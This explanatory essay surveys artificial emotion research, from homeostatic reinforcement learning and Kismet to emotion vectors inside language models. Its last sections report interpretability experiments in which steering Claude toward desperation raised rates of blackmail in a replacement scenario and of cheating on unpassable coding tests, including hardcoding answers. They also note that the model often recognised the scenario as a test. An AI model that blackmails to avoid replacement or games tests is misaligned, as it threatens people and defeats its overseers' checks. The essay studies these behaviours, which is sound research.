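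Biological detail adds more when it changes where or when a signal acts. Slow chemical signals helped simulated networks reproduce the long time constants of the mouse aggression attractor, although a computer can produce these without simulating chemicals. Controlling where a chemical acts may be more useful to engineers. *Position Paper* (2026), which calls neurotransmitters a missing dimension of artificial networks, cites work in which a simulated chemical spread through simple networks and eliminated catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. The chemical reached different connections during different tasks, so learning one task did not change the connections used for the other. A single learning rate for the whole network could not do this, but a programmer could get the same effect by giving each region its own rate.

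To test whether simulated neurons and neuromodulators help with emotion in particular, researchers would have to compare a robot like Krichmar's with one that used a few simple settings instead, was tuned with equal care and faced the same threats. Krichmar, the NEUCOGAR team, and Kajić and colleagues did not make this comparison.

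## Do artificial emotions need a body to maintain?

Krichmar's robot keeps working however high its simulated serotonin rises. An animal's emotional states help keep it alive, and some theorists think emotion exists for this purpose. If they are right, a robot may need something like a body to look after before it can have emotions.

### Emotion and the state of the body

In 1884 the psychologist William James argued that the feeling of fear follows the body's reaction to danger, reversing the usual account in which fear causes the reaction. In his view, when a dog charges at a woman, the sight of it makes her heart race and her legs move, and her feeling of fear is her perception of these changes. But hearts also race during joy and exercise, so bodily changes may be too similar to distinguish one emotion from another.

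The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio links feelings to homeostasis, the process of keeping vital variables such as temperature and energy within a workable range. Man and Damasio (2019) describe feelings as "a mental expression of the state of life in the body" in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Unpleasant feelings such as thirst motivate an animal to correct a variable that is leaving its range.

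More recent theories, including Anil Seth's and Lisa Feldman Barrett's, build on the idea that the brain predicts what the body will need. The woman's brain might raise her blood pressure before she runs, because it predicts that her muscles will need more oxygen. According to *Metacognitive Feelings*, these theories hold that emotion emerges from the regulation of internal variables such as blood pressure. *Affect, desire and interpretation* summarises Barrett's view that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are low-resolution sensations of the body's inner state, including hormone levels and heart rate. Her theory also addresses the problem of the racing heart, because it holds that the brain uses the situation as well as the heartbeat to construct fear or joy.

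S.M.'s panic when she inhaled carbon dioxide fits these theories well, since the threat came from inside her body. But her panic doesn't show that all emotions work this way. The theories also don't specify how a machine's needs should affect what it learns.

### Reward as the relief of a need

*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) traces one answer to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce their drives. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a rule for learning agents. Their agent has a drive, D, which measures how far its internal variables are from their ideal levels, or set points:

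D = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of a variable such as blood glucose, hᵢ* is its set point, and the sum runs over all the variables. The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward for any outcome is the reduction in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

If n = 4, m = 2 and there is only one variable, the drive is the square of the deficit. The same unit of food then has a different value in each situation:

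| Situation | Drive before | Drive after | Reward for one unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food deficit of 6 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| Food deficit of 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| No deficit | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Food deficit of 2 and water deficit of 6 | 36.2 | 36.0 | 0.2 |

Food is worth most to a hungry agent, is unpleasant to a full one, and matters little to a desperately thirsty one. The designer of the delivery robot had to set the value of a delivery at 10, whereas here the designer chooses the set points and exponents, and the value of each meal follows from them.

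The agent also has to discount later rewards. Suppose its deficit is 2. It could eat twice, for rewards of 3 and 1, or go hungry until the deficit is 3 and then eat three times, for rewards of −5, 5, 3 and 1. Both add up to 4, so an agent that did not discount would have no reason to avoid hunger. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating at once is worth 3.9 and going hungry first is worth about 2.7. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points.

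### What the simulated animals learned

Keramati and Gutkin's agents learned to prevent problems as well as correct them. In an earlier experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point.

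The agents also avoided risk. If the deficit is 4, a guaranteed 2 units of food is worth 16 − 4 = 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth only 8 on average. In a simulation with two compartments that offered the same average amount of food, the agent came to prefer the one with the more predictable supply.

A third simulation was about thirsty animals that pressed a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by having the agent estimate its reward from taste, before the water has any effect on the body. Their agent learned to press for water it could taste and stopped once it was no longer thirsty. The same assumption explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes like food but contains no energy.

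Their claim that such agents avoid life-threatening states is less convincing. They started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point and let each move one unit at a time. On average the agents returned to the set point, but at least one strayed 61 units from it. The simulated agents could not die, but if a deviation of 60 had been fatal, that agent would not have survived to learn from it.

People don't usually count hunger and thirst as emotions, but the drive has several properties of an emotional state. It varies in intensity, lasts until the agent meets the need, and changes how much the agent values everything else. Like a prediction error, though, it cannot be used to distinguish fear from anger.

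### When an agent can reset its needs

Researchers have since combined these rewards with deep learning. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies them to eating habits, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which sub-agents each learn to satisfy one need and compete to choose the next action.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what happens when an agent can relieve its needs without doing anything useful. The agents had to solve puzzles on a grid, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They had three growing "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with this action learned the door puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second puzzle,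 the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20.

Agents could earn more reward by solving the puzzle than by giving up. An agent that never solved it could earn at most 0.75, the drive it started with. One that reset its needs once or twice and then solved the puzzle could earn at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked. The agents didn't discover this. Their behaviour stayed close to random, so they were not simply addicted to the reset. In one version of the door puzzle, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run.

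A drug that abolished an animal's hunger would not put glucose in its blood, and the animal would eventually starve. Metoyer's agents were not harmed by resetting their needs, because those needs were only numbers.

### Kismet's drives

*Sociable Machines* (Breazeal, 2000) describes Kismet, an early example of a robot with regulated needs. Kismet was a robot head at MIT with movable eyes, eyebrows, ears and lips. *How to build robots that make friends and influence people* (Breazeal and Scassellati) describes its three drives: a social drive for contact with people, a stimulation drive for toys and a fatigue drive for rest. Each drive had an acceptable range. Without attention a drive drifted towards one end of its scale, and too much stimulation pushed it towards the other. When a drive left its range, Kismet acted to bring it back.

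The drives also affected Kismet's emotions. The program represented the robot's state as a point in a three-dimensional space of arousal, valence and stance (how ready the robot was to approach). Each emotion had a region in this space, and Kismet's current emotion was the one whose region had its centre closest to the point. Stance helped the program distinguish emotions such as fear and anger, which it would confuse using valence and arousal alone. Breazeal's *Affective Interaction between Humans and Robots* describes a related design in which fear has a closed stance and anger an open one.

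In one 50-second trial, Kismet began by looking sad and searching for a toy. A person held one up after about 13 seconds, and by 20 seconds the stimulation drive was satisfied. The person kept waving the toy, and at around 35 seconds the stimulation became excessive. Kismet looked displeased and then afraid. At 44 seconds it turned its head away, and the drive began to recover.

Kismet's drives helped determine which goal it pursued, whether it looked for faces or toys, and what its face expressed. When Breazeal asked five women to praise, scold, alert or soothe the robot, all of them used its face or posture to judge whether it had understood. But the drives tracked how much stimulation Kismet had received, not its power supply or the wear on its motors, so hours without company would have made it look sad but left it just as able to function.

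### Robots that can be harmed

Man and Damasio want a machine's needs to have real consequences for it. They object that AI researchers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and don't ask whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent machine should have its own goal of self-preservation.

Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains how this might work. A small cut poses little threat to a metal robot. A robot made of soft material with built-in sensors could detect a cut that threatened its interior and start a repair. Man and Damasio propose such a robot but do not report a working one. They expect it to develop its own ways of protecting itself, so its designers would not have to anticipate every danger.

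A machine that protects itself might endanger people. Man and Damasio propose giving it empathy, so that harm to others feels bad to it too. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tested a simple version with simulated agents that had to maintain their own energy. Agents helped a partner only when the partner's distress directly worsened their own state. Seeing the partner's internal state was not enough.

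In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to make a neural network vulnerable to its own choices. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits, which could also change its learning rate. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 digits, the network could accept or reject the current digit's effect. If it saw a 7, for example, it could raise its rate from 0.005 to 0.0055 or leave it unchanged. To decide, it tested a copy of itself at each rate on the digits it had just seen and chose the rate that gave better accuracy.

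The researchers then kept changing the task by swapping the labels of two digits, so that every 0 became a "nine" and every 9 a "zero". With no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With a swap every 100 digits, the ordinary network fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept learning. When the swaps stopped, the self-regulating network was slow to lower its learning rate again.

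This is good evidence that adjusting the learning rate helps, but weaker evidence that vulnerability does. Man and colleagues say that a network that misidentifies a digit may also mispredict the digit's effect on itself. In their published pseudocode, however, the effect depends on the label the network assigns, not on the correct label. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, the learning rate rises, as the network predicted. A program that simply tried a higher and a lower rate every 100 digits might do just as well, but the researchers compared their network only with networks whose learning rates were constant or changed randomly.

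### Valence as confidence in a model

Another group of theories, based on active inference, explains valence without requiring a body. In active inference, an agent uses a model of the world to predict what it will sense, and chooses actions that should bring about what it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) defines valence by changes in free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly the model fits what the agent senses. Valence is negative when free energy rises and positive when it falls. The agent learns faster when valence is negative.

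Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, instead link valence to how well the model is guiding action. Their agent gives each possible plan a score, G, called its expected free energy. A low score means that the plan should lead to results the agent prefers or teach it something useful. As new evidence arrives, the agent revises the probability that it will follow each plan. The change in its confidence depends on a quantity called affective charge:

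affective charge = Σ(p₀ − p₁)G

The sum runs over all the plans, and p₀ and p₁ are a plan's probabilities before and after the new evidence. Suppose going left has a score of 2 and going right a score of 4, and their initial probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. If the evidence changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the charge is (−0.2 × 2) + (0.2 × 4) = +0.4. The plan that already looked better has become more probable, so the agent becomes more confident in its model and its valence rises. If the probabilities instead change to 0.4 and 0.6, the charge is −0.6, and confidence and valence both fall. Confidence works much like the inverse temperature in Doya's scheme, since a confident agent nearly always chooses the plan with the best score.

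Hesp and colleagues simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm and a shock in the other. The rat could first visit a cue that showed which arm held the food. While the food stayed on the same side, the rat's valence became positive and it began to skip the cue. After the researchers swapped the food and the shock, its valence became negative, it lost confidence, and it went back to checking the cue. The simulation shows that the mechanism can produce sensible behaviour, but not that real rats use it.

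The simulated rat had no energy level to maintain, and its valence would work the same way if the food were points in a game. *Metacognitive Feelings* treats this kind of theory as compatible with bodily theories, because bodily theories explain how the brain regulates the body, while this kind gives a way to compute valence.

In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) added bodily needs to an active inference agent. The agent searched a grid of 36 squares for food and water and died if its hunger or thirst became too severe. It could not sense all its needs accurately at once. One version read every internal signal with 65% accuracy. Another was 90% accurate for the need it believed was most urgent and about 57% accurate for the others. The second version survived 41.4% of trials and the first 19.9%. A version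 that concentrated on its least urgent need did worse than both.

The urgent need also affected planning, and preventing this roughly halved the benefit. On easy layouts, an agent that always focused on hunger did equally well, so switching between needs helped mainly when the more urgent need alternated between hunger and thirst. Fear may help an animal similarly, by giving one concern priority in both perception and planning.

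### The interoceptive machine framework

*Interoceptive machine framework*, a review by Candia-Rivera (April 2026), combines several of these ideas in one design. A homeostatic part keeps variables such as energy, motor strain and temperature within a safe range. An allostatic part predicts threats to those variables and makes the agent more cautious before anything goes wrong, which Candia-Rivera compares to a gut feeling. An enactive part explores, so that the agent learns about its own internal workings as well as the world. For example, a delivery robot might learn how hot its motors get on a steep ramp.

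In the simplest version of the homeostatic part, the agent's reward is

r = task reward − λ × internal cost

where λ sets how much the internal cost matters. If overheating costs 5 and a delivery earns 10, then with λ = 1 the robot still gains 5 by overheating. With λ = 3 it loses 5. Subtraction alone therefore cannot guarantee that the robot protects itself, and Candia-Rivera adds a further layer that gives priority to actions that keep it stable.

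Candia-Rivera proposes disturbing such agents with noisy sensors or sudden loads on their motors, and comparing the full design with versions that have only one or two of the parts. Candia-Rivera mainly predicts that the full design will do best when an agent has to stay stable, adapt and explore at the same time. These experiments are still only plans. Grimbly and colleagues' study supports the general idea that internal needs should guide perception and planning, but it did not test this combination of parts.

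### Is a battery level a real need?

Man and colleagues criticize earlier "homeostatic" programs for merely keeping arbitrary numbers within a range. The same criticism could be made of a later design, *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025), whose agent regulates a computed "stress" level and has a "discomfort" that grows with the square of the distance from a set point. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* defends simulated needs by arguing that a homeostatic variable is not arbitrary if the agent's ability to function depends on it.

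One way to test whether an agent's need is real is to falsify its reading of the variable and see what goes wrong. If a robot's battery is nearly flat but its sensor reads full, the robot will soon stop, however much reward it has collected, so battery level is a real need by this test. When Metoyer's agents set their needs to zero, they lost time on the puzzle but did not break down, so those needs fail the test. Simulated hunger in Grimbly and colleagues' grid passes, because an agent that misread it would be more likely to die within the simulation.

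Sceptics can reply that this death is only a rule that ends the trial, and that a programmer could delete the rule. Candia-Rivera describes autopoietic enactivism, a strict school of thought which ties autonomy to a metabolism that continually produces the organism itself. Neither a battery nor a simulated stomach would meet that standard. A flat battery is also much less serious than starvation, because the robot will work as before once someone recharges it.

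Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, answer that the origin of a need doesn't matter if it plays the same role in perception, learning and action. Animals did not choose their set points, just as they did not choose their rewards. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution tuned these set points. But evolution eliminated animals whose set points failed to keep them alive, whereas a designer can give a program any set point.

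A real need is not enough for an emotional state. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out that a Roomba vacuum returns to its charger when its battery is low, yet people do not readily credit it with feelings. Whether it could feel anything is a separate question, but driving to a charger does not require a state that changes perception, learning and action together. An emotional state, defined by its effects, also does not seem to require a real need. Two robots with the same program and the same energy readings would learn the same things and become cautious at the same moments, even if one ran on a battery and the other on mains power with a simulated battery level. They would differ only when the readings were wrong, because then the first robot could run out of power and the second could not.

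## How do language models represent emotions?

Large language models can write convincingly as someone who is terrified or overjoyed, although they have no body to regulate or battery to recharge. EMA's designers gave it rules for emotion, but nobody gave language models such rules, so researchers have searched inside trained models for activity that corresponds to emotions.

### From text to activations

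A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer adds something to every token's numbers, partly by drawing on earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations, and together they work much like a population code in the brain. Google's Gemma-2-27B, for example, has 46 layers and uses 4,608 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is.

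In pretraining, developers adjust a model until it predicts human writing well. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, explains why this should lead the model to keep track of emotion. A frustrated customer words a complaint differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. A model that represents these emotions can therefore predict the next words better.

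Developers then train the model further to play the part of a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model also relies on what it learned about people in pretraining. Emotion concepts may therefore affect its own replies as well as its predictions about fictional characters.

### Extracting an emotion vector

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models. They had the model write 205,200 short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a towed car or an eviction notice. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and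 bodily sensations.

The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then averaged across all 1,200 stories for each emotion. Because every text was a short story, much of each emotion's average had nothing to do with that emotion. They removed this shared part by subtracting the average across all the emotions.

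The emotion vectors still contained differences unrelated to emotion. To find these, the researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and identified the directions in which its activations varied most, taking enough to account for half the variation. They then removed these directions from every emotion vector.

Suppose that a model had only two activations per token, that the first tracked sentence length, and that the second tracked how badly things were going for a character. With three emotions, the mean of the averages below is (8, 3):

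| Emotion | Average over its stories | After subtracting the mean | After removing the neutral direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (9, 6) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Sad | (7, 4) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Joyful | (8, −1) | (0, −4) | (0, −4) |

The neutral dialogues differ only in sentence length, so the last step sets the first number to zero. This leaves only one number, so "afraid" and "sad" point the same way. With thousands of activations, each emotion can have its own direction.

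Researchers measure an emotion at a given token by calculating how far the token's activations extend along the emotion's vector. They can also steer the model, which means adding a vector to its activations, or subtracting one, to see how behaviour changes. For example, adding an "afraid" vector of (0, 3) to a token at (5, 2) moves it to (5, 5), and the later layers then work with the altered numbers. Like optogenetics in mice, steering tests whether activity causes behaviour or merely accompanies it. In Claude, steering made the text fit the emotion and also changed the model's stated preferences and its conduct.

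### Valence and arousal in the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues next used principal component analysis to study how the 171 vectors were arranged. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene or reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

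These two components leave 59% of the variance unexplained, so the model distinguishes emotions in other ways too. Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety or sadness and grief, also had similar vectors.

The researchers did not find this structure particularly surprising, because they expected that a much simpler program might find something similar in the stories, or even in the emotion words alone. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested a version of this idea on Gemma-2-27B, using the fixed numbers the model assigns to each token before any layer processes the text. These numbers gave a correlation of 0.48 with valence, but only 0.18 with arousal. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. Much of the valence structure therefore comes from the words themselves, while the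 layers contribute most of the arousal structure.

### The same map in other models

In the closest replication of the Claude findings, Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and extracted vectors from a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained. The first two components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance. The valence correlation was 0.72 for Gemma and 0.81 for Claude, but with only 45 rated emotions, that gap could easily be due to chance.

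Hollowell nevertheless does not count arousal as replicated, because the result depended on how many emotions the analysis included. With random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median correlation between the second component and arousal fell to 0.43.

This version of Gemma had no training as an assistant, so its map must come from pretraining. Claude's emotional responses also seem to come largely from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after its assistant training and found that the activity of its emotion vectors correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Assistant training made vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active and "playful" and "exuberant" less active.

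*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, also organise emotions by valence. The researchers had each model write nine stories per emotion, then ran both sets through both models. The correlation with valence reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of more than 30 layers, whereas the figure for Claude comes from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

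Valence also appeared at different depths in the two models. In Gemma, the correlation peaked before the middle of the network and then collapsed. In Apertus, it was near zero until about halfway and then rose sharply. A researcher who checked only one depth could find valence in one model and miss it in the other.

The correlation between arousal and the second component depended heavily on which model had generated the stories. It never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories, but with Gemma's it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. Differences between models in such studies may therefore partly reflect differences in the text.

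All these stories came from language models, which may portray emotions more stereotypically than people do. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) instead used comments people had posted on Reddit. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment and recorded the models' activations. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart from the activations, and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. If a classifier could separate joy from anger 98% of the time but annoyance from anger only 70%, annoyance would be closer than joy to anger on the map.

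The maps were roughly V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Human ratings often form a similar shape, because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be high in arousal. The match with human ratings was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. But Choi and Weber used only the comments that each model had labelled correctly, about 19% of them for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, so the maps may make the models' handling of ordinary comments look tidier than it is.

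They also found that the maps curve slightly, but straight directions approximate them well. This is reassuring because emotion vectors and steering both rely on straight directions.

### Emotion maps from videos

Researchers can also map a model's emotion concepts from its choices, without access to its activations. Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, used 2,180 short videos from the collection that Horikawa and colleagues had shown to people in a scanner. They gave Qwen2-VL, which processes images and text, three videos at a time and asked which one evoked a noticeably different emotional response from the other two. Llama 3.1, which processes only text, received written descriptions instead. Together the models made more than 12 million choices.

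From these choices, the researchers calculated a list of 30 numbers for each video. To compare two videos, they multiplied the matching numbers in their lists and added up the results, which gives a similarity score, s. The probability that video k is the odd one out among videos i, j and k is then

P(k) = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢⱼ) + e^(sᵢₖ) + e^(sⱼₖ))

If two videos of puppies have a similarity of 2 with each other and 0 with a car crash, the predicted probability that the model picks the car crash as the odd one out is e²/(e² + 2), or about 79%. The program adjusted the lists until these probabilities fitted the model's choices as closely as possible.

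Many of the 30 numbers matched recognisable emotions, such as adoration for cute animals or triumph for victories. In Qwen2-VL's map, 13 of the 30 combined an emotion category with a broader dimension such as valence. A mixture of categories and dimensions also fitted Kragel and LaBar's brain scans best.

Du and colleagues then compared the maps with brain scans of five people who had watched the videos. Qwen2-VL's map matched brain activity better than Llama's did, and better than maps based on people's ratings of the videos. However, the researchers had simulated the human choices from ratings, so this did not show that the model's choices match the brain better than people's actual choices would. Qwen2-VL also had access to the images, so some of its advantage could come from visual content rather than emotion, as with EmoNet.

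*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study on 4 December 2026. According to 赵 (2026), in the China Science Daily article *硅基生命？*, the team added about 30,000 choices by 100 volunteers and compared them with those of 17 models. The match between Qwen2-VL's type of model and the brain remained after the researchers removed the effects of visual content, motion and general meaning. In regions involved in social thinking, the model's map predicted brain activity at least as well as human ratings did.

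The team argues that its method is better than asking for emotion labels, because a model asked for labels may only repeat what it learned in training. But the 2025 prompt told the models to describe their emotional response to each video before choosing, so emotion words could still have influenced the choices. Picking the odd one out also requires only emotion concepts, so S.M. might do well at it even with videos of threats that would not frighten her.

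### What makes a vector active

The maps show how emotions are arranged in a model, but not when each emotion vector becomes active. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, a user cheerfully reports that a painkiller has taken all their pain away and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in Claude's later layers. The user sounded just as happy at the higher dose, so the vector was responding to the danger rather than to the user's mood.

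The researchers describe the vectors as local, meaning that they track the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming words. To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotional tone. In one, a user announces putting all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to their activity just before the reply (r = 0.11). Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotions better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

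Claude also has separate vectors for the emotions of the person speaking and those of the other person in the conversation. The two sets are nearly at right angles, so activity along one reveals little about activity along the other. Neither set is specific to the assistant, since the same vectors appeared when the researchers swapped the speakers or renamed them "Person 1" and "Person 2". As far as the researchers could find, Claude uses the same vectors for its own character, the user and anyone in a story.

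Hollowell ran Gemma's emotion vectors over 47,274 documents and found that 90 of the 171 peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a common function word such as "the". The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, so the vectors are better at finding emotional passages than at identifying the exact word responsible.

### Attention in place of persistence

If emotion vectors are local, some other activity might represent a character's emotion continuously, even while the character talks about something else. To search for such activity, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or had no occasion to show it, and trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance.

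The classifier responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and its strongest responses were to passages with little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues rather than a general sign of a lasting emotion. They could not rule out a constantly active state that their methods missed, such as one that is not represented linearly.

Claude may not need such a state, because it can retrieve information from earlier text through attention. For each token, the model stores keys, which work like labels, and values, which hold content. At a later token, it compares a query with the earlier keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best.

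Suppose the word "terrified" stores a fear value of 8 and every other token stores 0. A later token that gives "terrified" an attention weight of 0.75 retrieves 8 × 0.75 = 6. A token 200 places after that could give it the same weight and also retrieve 6, while tokens in between about a spreadsheet could give it no weight and retrieve no fear. Over the same 200 tokens, a leaky integrator with a time constant of 100 tokens would fall from 8 to about 1.1.

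Some of the findings fit this explanation. When a text described one person as calm and another as feeling a different emotion, a later word such as "her" reactivated the vector for the right person's emotion in Claude's later layers. Emotional context could also carry over into neutral text. In one example, a user said their marriage was going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in words that were the same in both versions. In the later layers, the "happy" vector stayed more active throughout the party description when the marriage was going well.

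The recurrent networks that learned to classify reviews had to carry sentiment forward in their activity, much as the mouse hypothalamus sustains an aggressive state. A language model can instead retrieve the emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant, so its emotional responses depend closely on the text it can still access. If someone removed every mention of a frightening event from the conversation and ran the model again, it could not retrieve the fear.

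## Do emotion representations in language models work like emotions?

Claude's emotion vectors track the emotions in a text, but a program could do that without emotion affecting its decisions. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore steered the model by adding or subtracting these vectors, to see whether its preferences and behavior would change.

### What Claude prefers

The researchers wrote 64 activities, some appealing and some repugnant, and had Claude choose between every possible pair. They turned the choices into Elo scores, a system best known from chess that converts wins and losses into ratings. On the usual scale, the probability of choosing activity A over activity B is

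P(A) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" emotion vector was more active as Claude read them (r = 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (r = −0.74).

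To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Claude on the words describing half of the activities but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If Claude had liked two activities equally, it would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those most closely correlated with preference also tended to have the largest effects (r = 0.85).

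The vectors therefore influence choice, but this doesn't show that Claude was in a blissful state. The steering applied only to the words for an activity, so it may have worked like describing the activity as blissful. Similarly, a person can prefer a holiday that sounds blissful without feeling bliss while choosing.

The link with valence is also weaker in a larger set of tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, reports the preferences of four Claude models among 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real use. Preference correlated with arousal in all four models (0.35 to 0.43), but its correlation with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic suggests that the models often prefer tasks involving hard problems or people in difficulty, which are engaging but not necessarily pleasant.

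### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex reads that the company is about to replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers counted how often Claude used the affair to threaten him. They steered with vectors 5% as long as the model's typical activations:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
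|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |

These figures come from an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version did not blackmail anyone because it so often identified the scenario as a test.

Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so negative valence alone doesn't explain the effect of desperation. A small amount of anger made blackmail more common, but with a large amount Claude told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and Claude expressed fewer moral reservations.

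The researchers also gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude could admit this or cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into its code. When the researchers went from strongly subtracting the "desperate" representation to strongly adding it, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same change for "calm" reduced the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

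One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language could. The test lists happened to be evenly spaced, like 0, 1, 2, 3, so a short formula gave their sums. In one run, Claude wrote a program that checked only the first ten numbers for even spacing and then applied the formula. The program would pass the tests but give a wrong total for a list whose eleventh number was out of place. Without steering, Claude cheated on this task 30% of the time. With moderate steering towards desperation or away from calm, it cheated every time.

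### Why desperate cheating can look composed

Claude's reasoning in that task showed no obvious emotion when the researchers added "desperate", but it included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." when they subtracted "calm". They did not establish the reason for the difference.

One likely reason is that steering changes probabilities, and a change large enough to change a close decision can still leave an outburst unlikely. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of both cheating and an outburst by seven. A 30% chance of cheating becomes 75%, but a 0.1% chance of an outburst becomes only 0.7%. Visible signs of emotion generally increased with the strength of steering, as we would expect from this explanation.

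The vectors also affect different words. The "calm" vector directly makes swear words less likely, so subtracting it makes them more likely. The "desperate" vector raises the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", which rarely belong in a discussion of code. Whatever the full explanation, an engineer who read only Claude's words could miss the state that was making it cheat.

### Steering small models

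Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). A separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 comparisons. In GPT-2, the smallest model, doubling the strength of "calm" cut the estimated probability that a text was angry from 94.5% to 4.1%.

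Strong steering made some models repeat themselves and made one version of Llama produce almost meaningless text. Steering in English also made Qwen, a multilingual model, produce Chinese words with related meanings.

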